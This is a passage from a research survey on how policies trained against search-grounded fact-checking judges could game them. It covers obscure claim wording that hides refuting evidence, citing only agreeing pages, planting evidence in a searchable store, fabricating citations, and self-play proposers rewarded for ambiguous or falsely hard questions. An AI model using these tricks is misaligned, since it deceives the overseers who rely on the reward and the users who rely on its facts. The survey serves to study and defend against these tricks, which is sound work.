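The same instruction might work better for a judge, because a claim already specifies the name, date and amount that the evidence has to match. But the judge could become too strict. A page may use an older name for the museum or round the number of visitors, and a judge that requires an exact match would reject this good evidence, much as the extra rules in Pavlíček and colleagues' system overturned some correct verdicts.

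## Can the policy steer what its judge retrieves?

The policy has some influence over which pages the judge reads, and a misleading page can distort the reward only if the judge reads it. Many judges build their search queries from the policy's claims, so the policy's wording affects the search results. Some judges read only the sources that a response cites, which lets the policy choose the evidence. In principle, a policy with write access to the evidence store could also add false evidence to it.

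Researchers have measured how wording changes search results and how often chatbots cite poor sources, but they haven't measured either in a policy as it trains against a search-grounded judge. The idea that a policy could change the store its judge searches is still hypothetical.

### Wording a claim so that the evidence stays hidden

*SUCEA* (2025), which presents a method for checking claims that people wrote to fool search systems, includes the false test claim that critics faulted Theodore Dreiser's novel *Sister Carrie* for "taking the Lord's title in vain." According to the evidence, they faulted it for never mentioning the name of God.

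A plainer version would be that critics faulted the book for taking the name of God in vain. Both versions are false in the same way, but the plainer one shares the words "name" and "God" with the sentence that refutes it, so a keyword search is more likely to find that sentence. Google can match some synonyms, which should make the difference smaller.

Under a contradiction-based reward, the obscure wording helps a false claim pass. If the judge finds the refuting sentence 60% of the time with the plain wording and 30% with the obscure one, and reads it correctly 90% of the time, the claim's chance of passing rises from 46% to 73%. Under a support-based reward, neither wording should earn credit. To earn any, the policy would need wording that retrieves text agreeing with the false claim, such as phrases used by people who believe a rumor.

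Leaving out context can also change what a search finds. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a claim about a man's position on government regulations that doesn't specify which ones. A fact-checker might find that he opposed rules on AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though this evidence doesn't conflict with the sentence the claim was extracted from. A vague claim could also appear to be supported by evidence about a different subject.

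*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gives an idea of how much a judge's accuracy can depend on what it retrieves. Language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate when they received evidence chosen by annotators instead of the results of a simple word-matching search. On a collection of climate claims, whose informal language often didn't match the evidence, models were less accurate with the retrieved text than with the claim alone. Nobody had reworded the claims to test the effect of wording, so these numbers also include search failures with other causes.

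### Does a slanted search change the verdict?

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) deliberately slanted a fact-checker's searches. The fact-checker, HerO, has a language model write imaginary fact-checking passages about a claim, then searches for real text that resembles them. The researchers told the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, to support the claim, refute it or give a balanced view, and changed nothing else. They tested these three versions and the standard HerO on 500 AVeriTeC claims.

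The slant had a large effect on the search results. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two searches as the number of documents both found divided by the number either found. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions, and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. They say roughly half the documents were unique to each slant, which is a little too high. If both searches return the same number of documents, about 41% of each list is missing from the other at an overlap of 0.42, and about 28% at 0.56.

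The verdicts changed much less. Compared with the standard version, the supporting version labeled 4 percentage points more claims as supported and 4 points fewer as refuted, or about 20 claims out of 500. With the other two versions, the share of claims given each label changed by no more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that most verdicts may depend on a few important documents, or that the different documents may have had similar content.

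These are net changes, so verdicts that switched in opposite directions could have cancelled out. For one false claim about a politician, the four versions of the system gave three different verdicts.

Llama also refused to write supporting passages for 94 of the 500 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. In every other version, refusals affected at most five claims. Some of the difference in search results therefore comes from refusals rather than slanted arguments. The refusals may also have weakened the slant on false claims, where a policy would benefit from it. The use of a small model and a single system further limits the result.

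Even so, a consistent 4-point effect could matter in training. In a biography with 25 claims, it amounts to one claim, or 0.04 in factual precision.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found larger effects in search agents answering questions. They made up people and events so that the agents couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with 19 to 29 short documents, including equal sets supporting a right answer and a wrong one. The agents could search or open a document up to eight times in total.

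In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table shows how many percentage points worse the agent did than when asked the same question without a suggestion. A negative number means it did slightly better.

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Drop in runs where the search returned evidence against the suggestion | Drop in runs where the agent opened such evidence |
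|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

For the two GPT models, the suggestion changed the search, and the results often didn't include the evidence against it. Qwen3-Next's results usually included such evidence, but the model opened it less often than before. Three other models opened it almost as often as before but still answered less accurately. The suggestion had no detectable effect on the remaining three. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

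The GPT models may have searched for evidence that agreed with the user, or may have just copied the suggested name into their queries. Xiao and Yu can't separate these explanations, because their search tool ranks documents by shared words. The distinction hardly matters for a judge like VeriScore, whose query always contains the name.

Other features of the experiment probably make the effect larger than it would be for a judge. The agents may have deferred to a user who said they believed the claim, and a judge has no such user. The documents for the two answers also used separate vocabularies, while a real web page that corrects an error often repeats the error's wording.

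The wording of a query can also change the order of the results. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, putting the document supporting the wrong answer above the one supporting the right answer made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. VeriScore's judge sees all its search results at once, so it may be less sensitive to their order than a judge that decides which pages to open.

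### Choosing the citations

If a judge checks a response only against the sources it cites, the policy doesn't need to influence a search. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent with a citation reward of this kind. A language model extracts the claims and gives each cited claim 1 point if its cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. It also checks whether the snippets are relevant, whether each citation matches a snippet in the agent's collection, and whether each uncited claim needed a citation.

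Suppose the agent finds ten pages about Yo-Yo Ma. Nine give his birth year as 1955 and one gives 1951. If the agent writes 1951 and cites the one wrong page, the citation is valid and relevant, and it fully supports the claim. The judge never receives the other nine pages. VeriScore would probably find the conflict in its own search and deny credit.

Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of selective citation in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions behind a question. When asked whether making a wish in a dream leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such answers were or whether the reward caused them. But they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it warned that citations would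 eventually not be enough to judge accuracy.

A more accurate citation checker solves only part of this problem. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, and the researchers deliberately introduced wrong dates, irrelevant sources and other errors into about 60% of them. Six models, including two of the eight tested, proposed the labels, and a person reviewed every label.

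The models had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75 for recognizing claims that their sources supported. The differences could be due to chance, and the expensive models weren't reliably better. But models with similar scores made very different errors. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. Their F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%.

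If the judge's verdict were used as a reward, replacing an unsupported claim with a supported one would therefore raise the chance of credit by about 68 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini and 51 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4-mini is the more lenient judge but gives the stronger signal, at least until the policy learns which unsupported claims the judge accepts. Leung and colleagues worry that a strict judge could instead teach a policy to hedge or cite less.

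The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error. This suggests that a policy would have trouble earning credit by misrepresenting its sources. But the altered claims didn't include false claims that the cited page supports, which a selective policy would make and even a perfect citation checker would accept.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured a related problem in ordinary chatbots. Ten models with web search answered 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the researchers could evaluate 761,495 citations. They scored how faithfully each answer reflected its source, how well that type of source suited the subject (a personal blog scores poorly on a medical question), and how well the source's purpose matched what the user wanted to know.

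In 30.6% of cases, the answer distorted its source or made a claim the source didn't contain. In 27.1%, the type of source didn't suit the subject. A judge that checked only faithfulness would miss most cases of the second problem. The published counts imply that at least 28% of the citations it would pass came from unsuitable sources.

GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%). On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health while others cited marketing blogs.

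The researchers used GPT-4o mini to classify the sources, and a source classified as unsuitable isn't necessarily wrong. Differences between providers explained 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. This suggests that the search system matters more than how a model picks from its results, although models from the same provider also have similar training. The study shows that a citation can pass a faithfulness check and still be a poor choice, but it doesn't show that models learned to cite poor sources because a reward favored those sources.

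### Changing what the judge can find

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues described a more direct possibility, that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. They thought reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this if the model ever happened to do it, even without a human demonstration.

To plant evidence for its judge, the policy would need a tool that can publish or edit text somewhere the judge searches. The judge would then have to retrieve that text before scoring the response, or a later response on the same subject, and accept it as evidence.

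A policy could influence what its judge retrieves more easily in a private document store than on the open web. Suppose a company trains an agent that can save notes to the same collection its judge searches. The agent might save a note with a wrong date, and the judge could later retrieve that note as support for the same date in the agent's answer. The judge would then reward the error, even if the agent hadn't saved the note to influence the judge.

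As of October 2026, there seems to be no published training run in which a policy changed what its judge later retrieved. That isn't very reassuring, because most policies trained with search-grounded judges have had no way to do so. WebGPT, for example, could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT very low, but argued that developers should meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training.

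### How training could find these tricks by accident

A policy doesn't need to understand its judge, or intend to deceive it, to learn wording that the judge lets through. Suppose it expresses a false claim with wording B a fraction $p$ of the time and wording A otherwise, and these earn average rewards $r_B$ and $r_A$. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the log-odds of choosing B, $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at the rate

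$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \propto p(1-p)(r_B - r_A)$$

The rate depends only on how often the policy already uses each wording and how much reward each earns, not on whether B earns more because it is clearer or because it hides the evidence. With the *Sister Carrie* numbers above, the difference in reward is 0.27. Training would shift the policy toward the obscure wording about 25 times as fast if the policy already used it half the time as it would if the policy used it 1% of the time. GRPO's rescaling and KL penalty would change the speed and limit how far the policy shifts, but the pressure would still come from the difference in reward.

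Similarly, if an agent sometimes cites the one page that agrees with its answer and sometimes a page that doesn't, a citation checker rewards it for citing the page that agrees. But if the policy can't edit the evidence store, its probability $p$ of doing so is zero, and training can't increase it.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in search agents rewarded for correct answers and proper formatting. One agent, DeepResearcher, used a narrower and narrower selection of its tools as training went on. The paper also describes agents that search but don't base their reasoning on the results, and it calls both patterns "tool-call hacking." The narrowing alone is weak evidence of hacking, because an agent could also concentrate on the tool that works best. But we can test whether an agent relies on its search results, because changing them should change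 its reasoning if it does.

Made-up references could earn reward too if the judge never opens them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more after this training than before it.

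Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated answers only on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A reward like this could teach a model to fabricate citations, but Naboulsi didn't change the reward during training and considers the cause unproven. The trained models may have been better at following the instruction to give citations. Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication most on the questions that most encouraged it, but it didn't.

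Some developers already expect this kind of gaming. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to review papers and respond to reviews, penalizes responses with more than 3.5 citations per source. The penalty discourages citing the same source repeatedly, but an agent could still choose one convenient source and cite it once.

### Making the judge harder to steer

A judge could write its queries from the user's prompt alone. The policy's wording would then have no effect on the search, but the results might not cover what the policy wrote. For example, if the policy wrote that Yo-Yo Ma kept his first cello under his bed, a search for his biography probably wouldn't confirm or refute it.

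A compromise is to turn each claim into a question that leaves out the answer. "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?" doesn't favor pages with the wrong year, and "What did critics dislike about *Sister Carrie*?" avoids the odd phrase about the Lord's title. The policy's claims still determine which questions the judge searches for, so the policy could avoid subjects that the judge can check.

Bakke and Heggelund's balanced version partly tests whether searching with neutral text helps. It scored 0.522 on AVeriTeC's combined measure of evidence and verdicts, higher than the supporting version, which slants the text towards the claim (0.48), but only slightly higher than HerO's standard method (0.518). The balanced version wasn't quite neutral, though, because its search results resembled those of the refuting version more than those of the supporting one.

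*SUCEA* instead uses the results of a first search to rewrite each part of the claim in words closer to the evidence, then searches again. This should help with claims like the one about *Sister Carrie*, but the rewriting depends on the results of the original wording. If the first search finds nothing relevant, the second may not do much better.

The judge could also look for evidence against each claim. Xiao and Yu told their agents to do this after the user had suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 points for GLM-5, and it also rose for both GPT models. GLM-5 opened opposing evidence only 1.5 points more often, so most of its improvement must have come from using the evidence better. But MiniMax opened opposing evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. A developer would therefore have to test the instruction on the model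 that serves as the judge.

Adding one search per claim for opposing evidence would also double VeriScore's 33 searches per response, and it still wouldn't find evidence against an invented detail that no page discusses. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence for and against a claim. This could expose selective citation if the opposing model found the pages the policy had left out, though the judge would still have to decide which side was right.

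For citations, the main remedy is for the judge to run its own search as well as read the cited pages. Ma and colleagues' method instead tests whether an agent used its sources. The agent must state whether each search result was useful and which parts it relied on. The method then alters that evidence and rewards the agent if its assessment changes appropriately. It can't show whether the agent chose its sources fairly.

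Saving the evidence before training prevents the policy from changing it and makes the judge's results easier to reproduce. But the policy's wording can still affect which saved passages the judge reads, as with Binary RAR. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also warns that a reward based on an old copy can favor outdated facts. If a museum gets a new director after the developer saves its page, the judge would reward the old name and could penalize the correct one.

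Denying the policy write access takes less work than any of these measures, and it stops the policy from editing pages directly even when the judge searches the live web. The policy can still influence retrieval through its wording and citations, and blocking write access may be harder to guarantee than it seems. OpenAI noted that even following links can have side effects, and a very capable system might find a way around its restrictions. Nakano and colleagues therefore also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a monitored chance to misbehave so that developers can catch the behavior early.

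## What changes in self-play, when a model also sets the tasks or picks the claims to check?

A policy that only answers prompts can influence its judge through wording and citations. In self-play, the policy also writes the questions or picks the claims to check, so it affects what the reward measures. Developers use self-play because a model can produce far more training tasks than people can write.

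Two copies of a model can make the same error, and self-play can then reinforce it. Suppose one copy generates a question about when Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the other wrongly answers 1951 in six of eight attempts. R-Zero, a self-play system that uses no documents, treats the most common answer as correct, so it would reward the six wrong attempts, and training would make 1951 even more likely.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why self-play without documents stalls. False statements build up as the model trains on its own questions and answers, and the copy of the model that writes the questions has no information that the copy that answers them lacks.

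SPICE therefore gives documents to only one of its two roles. As the Challenger, the model reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. As the Reasoner, the same model sees only the question and has to answer from memory. A rule-based program then compares the two answers. If the Reasoner is right in a share $p$ of its eight attempts, the Challenger earns

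$$r_C = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

This reward is 1 when half of the eight attempts succeed, 0.37 when one does, and 0.04 when all or none do. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions of medium difficulty.

Average scores on math and general reasoning tests rose by 5.7 to 11.9 points for the four models that Liu and colleagues trained, and SPICE beat R-Zero on all four. The tests don't measure whether the models made fewer false claims in long answers.

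The documents don't guarantee correct answers either. SPICE accepts any question in the right format and doesn't separately check that the passage supports the Challenger's answer. If the Challenger misreads a passage and the Reasoner makes the same mistake half the time, the Challenger earns the full reward for that question.

### Testing a question on its writer's own search results

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) added such a check. It trains a search agent to answer short questions, using one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer receives an answer, such as "Castle Drogo", searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and writes a question with that answer. For Castle Drogo, the proposer asked for the 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who helped create the garden at Hestercombe House.

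Simple rules discard questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching. The remaining questions go through a test that Lu and colleagues call RAG verification. A language model receives everything the proposer's searches returned, mixed with four unrelated documents, and has to answer the question without searching. The question passes only if the model gives the intended answer.

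The solver then gets the question alone and tries it five times, with its own searches. Each attempt $j$ earns $r_j = 1$ if a language model judges that it matches the intended answer, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar r$ as the average, the proposer earns $1-\bar r$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the updates follow

$$g_{\text{proposer}} = (1-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid a^*)$$

$$g_{\text{solver}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{r_j-\bar r}{|\rho_j|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\rho_j \mid q)$$

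where $a^*$ is the given answer, $q$ the question, $\tau$ the text the proposer wrote, and $\rho_j$ the text of attempt $j$, with length $|\rho_j|$. The proposer's update is a simple method called REINFORCE, and the solver's is a version of GRPO. If two of the five attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.6, the successful attempts get an advantage of 0.6 and the others get −0.4. If all five fail, the proposer earns the maximum of 1, but the solver learns nothing.

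Lu and colleagues tested the agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Starting model | Before | After Search Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 22.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 41.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Search-R1-7B (already trained to search) | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 55.1% | 58.5% |

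The gain was largest for the base model, which had never learned to follow instructions, and smallest for the agent that could already search well. Part of the base model's gain probably comes from learning to use the search tool and to give an answer at all.

Both the proposer and the solver had to learn. When only the solver trained, the instruction-tuned 7B model reached 44.2%, because the solver soon mastered the fixed proposer's questions. When only the proposer trained, the model reached 41.7%.

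Checking the questions mattered about as much as training both roles, and nearly all the benefit of self-play depended on removing bad questions. Before any training, the same model averaged 48.2% on simple questions and 36.5% on those that require several linked facts. Self-play without the check raised these scores only to 49.5% and 36.7%, while self-play with the check and four unrelated documents raised them to 60.0% and 41.6%.

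The method uses a good deal of outside help, although Lu and colleagues describe it as working without supervision. The 50,000 answers come from public training sets, including the training sets of two of the seven tests. The model that checks the questions has 32 billion parameters, over four times as many as most of the models it helped train.

The training can also collapse easily. In the standard version, an invalid question gets a reward of zero. When Lu and colleagues changed this to −0.1, the proposer's writing became more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The solver's reward kept rising, but only because it was training on the same small pool of old questions.

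### Why a question can pass and still be bad

Passing the test shows only that a reader given the proposer's pages can reach the intended answer, not that the pages are right. Suppose the proposer has to write a question with the answer "Lang Lang" and finds a page that wrongly calls him a close collaborator of Yo-Yo Ma. The question "Which pianist is Ma's close collaborator?" would pass, and the solver would earn reward for finding the same page. Lang Lang is a real person and came from a trusted list of answers, but the list doesn't include matching questions that could be used to check the proposer's.

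A proposer's question may have more than one correct answer. One proposer, given the name Otis Williams as the answer, wrote the question "Temptations singer". Its search had returned Williams's own page, so the reader chose him. But the Temptations have had many singers, and in one attempt the solver answered David Ruffin, which is also correct, and got no reward.

The proposer's reward encourages questions with several equally good answers. If a question passes the check with probability $v$ and the solver succeeds with probability $s$, the proposer earns $v(1-s)$ on average. Suppose a fair but difficult question passes 90% of the time and the solver gets it right half the time. The proposer then earns 0.45 on average. If a question with five equally good answers passes just as often, but the solver picks the intended one only 20% of the time, the proposer earns 0.72.

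The unrelated documents help catch some ambiguous questions. After reading five biographies, a proposer could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer only within those five. An unrelated page about someone born earlier would show that the question is ambiguous. But four random documents will rarely mention another member of the Temptations, so they would rarely reveal that a question fits more than one member. With seven unrelated documents instead of four, the check became less reliable and accuracy on the harder questions fell to 35.9%.

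Changing the reward also helps. SPICE's formula would give a reward of 1 to a question whose answers are marked correct half the time and 0.67 to one whose answers are marked correct 20% of the time, so the fair question earns more. *Dr. Zero* (2026), whose proposer starts without a list of answers, likewise gives little reward when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. But a question with two good answers could still have a success rate of 50% and earn the maximum reward.

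### Questions that only look difficult

A low success rate also doesn't show that a question requires much research. Lu and colleagues give an example where the proposer had to write a question that takes three searches and has the answer "George Smith". The proposer asked which politician set up an important fur-trading store in Alberta. The solver searched three times, but it was rewording the same query, and a single page about George P. Smith was enough to answer the question.

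*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions pseudo multi-hop. *Dr. Free* (2026) shows another self-play system degenerating severely into them, and points out that a reward based only on the solver's success can't detect them. Dr. Free's own proposer starts from a fixed evidence structure, and its reward doesn't depend on the solver's attempts. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) still rewards difficulty but makes the proposer build questions from a network of linked facts, which limits how obscure or incoherent the questions can become.

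SearchMaster uses one policy as both proposer and solver, and both roles can search the same collection of about 15 million documents. The proposer starts from a random document, finds a connected one, and continues until it has a chain of linked facts. It then writes a question that should require the whole chain. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the verifier, checks that the question is valid, that the chain makes sense, and that the documents support the answer. It also rejects questions it can answer from memory.

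The proposer writes eight questions per starting document, and the solver attempts each surviving question eight times, seeing only the question. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the proposer's reward depends on $h_{\min}$, the smallest number of different search queries in any successful attempt:

$$r = 0.2 + 0.8\,\min\left(\frac{h_{\min}}{10},\,1\right)$$

The proposer earns 0.2 for a question that the solver always or never gets right, 0.1 for one that is invalid or needs no search, and 0 for an incomplete one. It gets −0.5 if it hardly searched or opened documents. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for not using its tools.

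Both roles also lose up to 0.5 for opening too many documents relative to their searches:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.5\cdot\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{documents opened}}{\text{searches}} - 1.5,\;0,\;1\right)$$

Suppose three attempts succeed, after 4, 7 and 12 different searches. The reward for the question is then 0.52. If the proposer opened twice as many documents as it ran searches, a penalty of 0.25 reduces the reward to 0.27.

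Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on questions from 1,280 starting documents. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult search questions with its own document collection, to measure the effect of each part.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| Basic self-play, rewarding a 50% success rate | 45.2% |
| With evidence chains | 53.3% |
| With the search-depth reward | 52.9% |
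| With both | 57.7% |
| With both and the penalty for opening documents | 60.2% |

Basic self-play with the same filters produced half of the total gain. The last step added only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Average accuracy across six benchmarks, five of which use the live web, rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, and from 51.3% to 62.5% for a 27-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that self-play can teach a model to search, though the benchmarks measure short answers.

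The questions improved as well. Tan and colleagues had another language model, GLM-5, label 10,000 questions from each of three proposers:

| Proposer | Needs several documents | One lookup is enough | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained, evidence-chain prompt | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained, evidence-chain prompt | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

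The search-depth reward has its own weaknesses. It counts different queries whether or not they are useful, so the three reworded searches for George Smith would count as a depth of three. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward if the solver matches the intended answer only once, after ten searches.

A frozen verifier can't drift along with the policy, but it retains the starting model's factual errors, and it reads pages that the proposer picked. Rejecting questions that the verifier can answer from memory may also concentrate errors from the documents. Suppose 2% of the candidate questions have a wrong answer because a page is wrong. If the verifier can produce half of the correct answers from memory and none of the wrong ones, the filter removes 49% of all candidates, and the share with a wrong answer rises to 3.9%. The filter does remove a question based on a popular misconception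 if the verifier gives the same wrong answer from memory.

### A critic that picks the claim

Self-play can also train a model to write long texts, which have no single right answer. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a generator, which writes a biography, and a critic, which names one claim in it that is probably false. A validator then checks only that claim. If the validator finds the claim false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

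The validator is a search-grounded judge. It first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic pointed to, so the critic can't win by inventing an error. It then uses FActScore's method to compare the claim with Wikipedia and returns true or false.

In theory, one check can do the work of many. A biography $a$ about a person $s$ is free of errors only if its worst claim passes, so Wu and colleagues write the objective as

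$$\max_{\pi_g}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where $\pi_g$ is the generator, $\pi_c$ the critic, and $R$ is 1 if claim $c$ passes. A perfect critic would always find the worst claim, and the generator could then earn reward only by writing biographies without any errors. This is an all-or-nothing standard like Binary RAR's, but it depends on the critic's skill.

The generator writes ten biographies for each of 120 people, and the critic makes four proposals for each biography. DPO trains the generator to prefer biographies that pass and the critic to prefer proposals that expose errors. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 other people, with Qwen3-8B as the starting model. FactTune-FS is Tian and colleagues' method of checking every claim, and ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model that does no fact-checking.

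| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC matched or slightly beat exhaustive checking with 5.7 times fewer checks. One round of training takes 4,800 checks with RLAC, compared with about 36,000 if the validator checks all 30 or so claims in each biography. The reduction was smaller for four-sentence biographies (4.4 times) and larger for answers about medical conditions (6.8 times). These counts don't include the computation needed to run and train the critic.

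RLAC's lead in precision is small but seems unlikely to be due to chance. Over three runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% and FactTune-FS 79.3%, with standard deviations below two points. However, FActScore both supplied the training signal and measured the results, so these scores don't independently confirm that the biographies became more accurate.

The critic relies on what it already knows, as its prompt requires, and doesn't search. The critic and the generator start from the same model, so the critic may miss errors they share. Training on the validator's verdicts can partly correct this by teaching the critic which kinds of claims tend to fail. In one example, the untrained critic disputed that the scholar Amina Wadud is based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim that she led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, on the grounds that the prayer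 took place in a church hall.

Wu and colleagues froze the critic to test how much its training matters. With Qwen3-4B, precision was about the same with the frozen critic (82.5%) as with the trained one (81.7%). But the number of supported claims, which was 19.6 before training, fell to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose to 21.6 with the trained one. The generator had apparently learned to avoid what the frozen critic looked for, partly by saying less. When the validator gave random verdicts instead, precision fell slightly below its starting level.

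### When the validator finds nothing

Missing evidence affects some kinds of claims much more than others, and the critic can learn which ones. This makes it more dangerous than random verdicts, which reward no particular kind of claim.

A validator that can answer only "true" or "false" has to give unsettled claims one of those labels. The table shows the critic's chance of winning with each kind of claim, using the earlier made-up rates for well-documented and obscure subjects.

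| Claim the critic names | Missing evidence counts as "false" | Missing evidence counts as "true" |
|---|---|---|
| True, well-documented subject | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| False, well-documented subject | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| True, obscure subject | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| False, obscure subject | 0.995 | 0.045 |

If a claim counts as false when no evidence is found, the critic can win 82% of the time by naming claims that are true but obscure. Naming a doubtful claim about a well-documented subject is a better strategy only if the critic is at least 83% sure that the claim is false. A critic trained this way could become good at finding gaps in Wikipedia instead of errors in the biography.

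Letting a critic pick the claim to check would also put much more pressure on the generator to drop true but obscure claims than checking every claim does. In a biography with 30 true claims, one of them obscure, dropping the obscure claim raises the expected score under factual precision from 0.79 to 0.81. If a critic always picks that claim, dropping it raises the chance of passing the check from 18% to 81%.

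If missing evidence counts as "true", errors about obscure subjects mostly go unpenalized, as with any contradiction-based reward. The critic does better by disputing a true claim about a well-documented subject (0.09) than an invented claim about an obscure one (0.045), so it learns not to dispute the invented claims.

RLAC's validator probably leans towards "false", since FActScore checks whether the retrieved text supports a claim. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the critic won because Wikipedia didn't cover a claim. Their experiment used people from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, which should make such cases less common. The number of supported claims rose during training, so the generator did more than delete obscure claims, but it may have replaced some that were true with facts that Wikipedia covers.

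A validator with a third verdict, "unsettled", would remove much of the problem. Suppose the critic gets 1 when the evidence contradicts the claim, −1 when it supports the claim, and 0 when the claim stays unsettled. With the same rates, the average reward for a false claim is 0.40 if the subject is well documented and 0.04 if it is obscure. For a true claim, the average is −0.72 if the subject is well documented and −0.16 if it is obscure. Both kinds of false claim now bring a higher average reward than either kind of true claim. But the reward is still ten times as high for a well-documented error as for an obscure one, so the critic would rarely pick the made-up claims that are hardest to check.

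## How can one tell that the reward no longer tracks the truth?

A rising reward can mean that the policy makes fewer false claims, or that it makes more of the false claims its judge accepts. The training record alone can't distinguish these cases, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each response.)

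The argument compares two situations with the same prompts, starting model and judge. Everything the judge accepts is correct in the first, while some of it is wrong in the second. The judge gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same updates and logs. An alarm based only on those logs will therefore go off equally often in both situations.

Suppose a judge never rejects a correct response, it accepts a share $p$ of all responses, and a share $q$ of the accepted responses are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 30% to 60%, the average reward rises by 30 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 35% to 32%.

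Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a small model to replace digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. The researchers first taught the model to copy the hint, so it didn't have to discover the trick, and then trained it with GRPO. After that, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also revealed the true label of a quarter of the accepted responses and used these labels to correct the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct.

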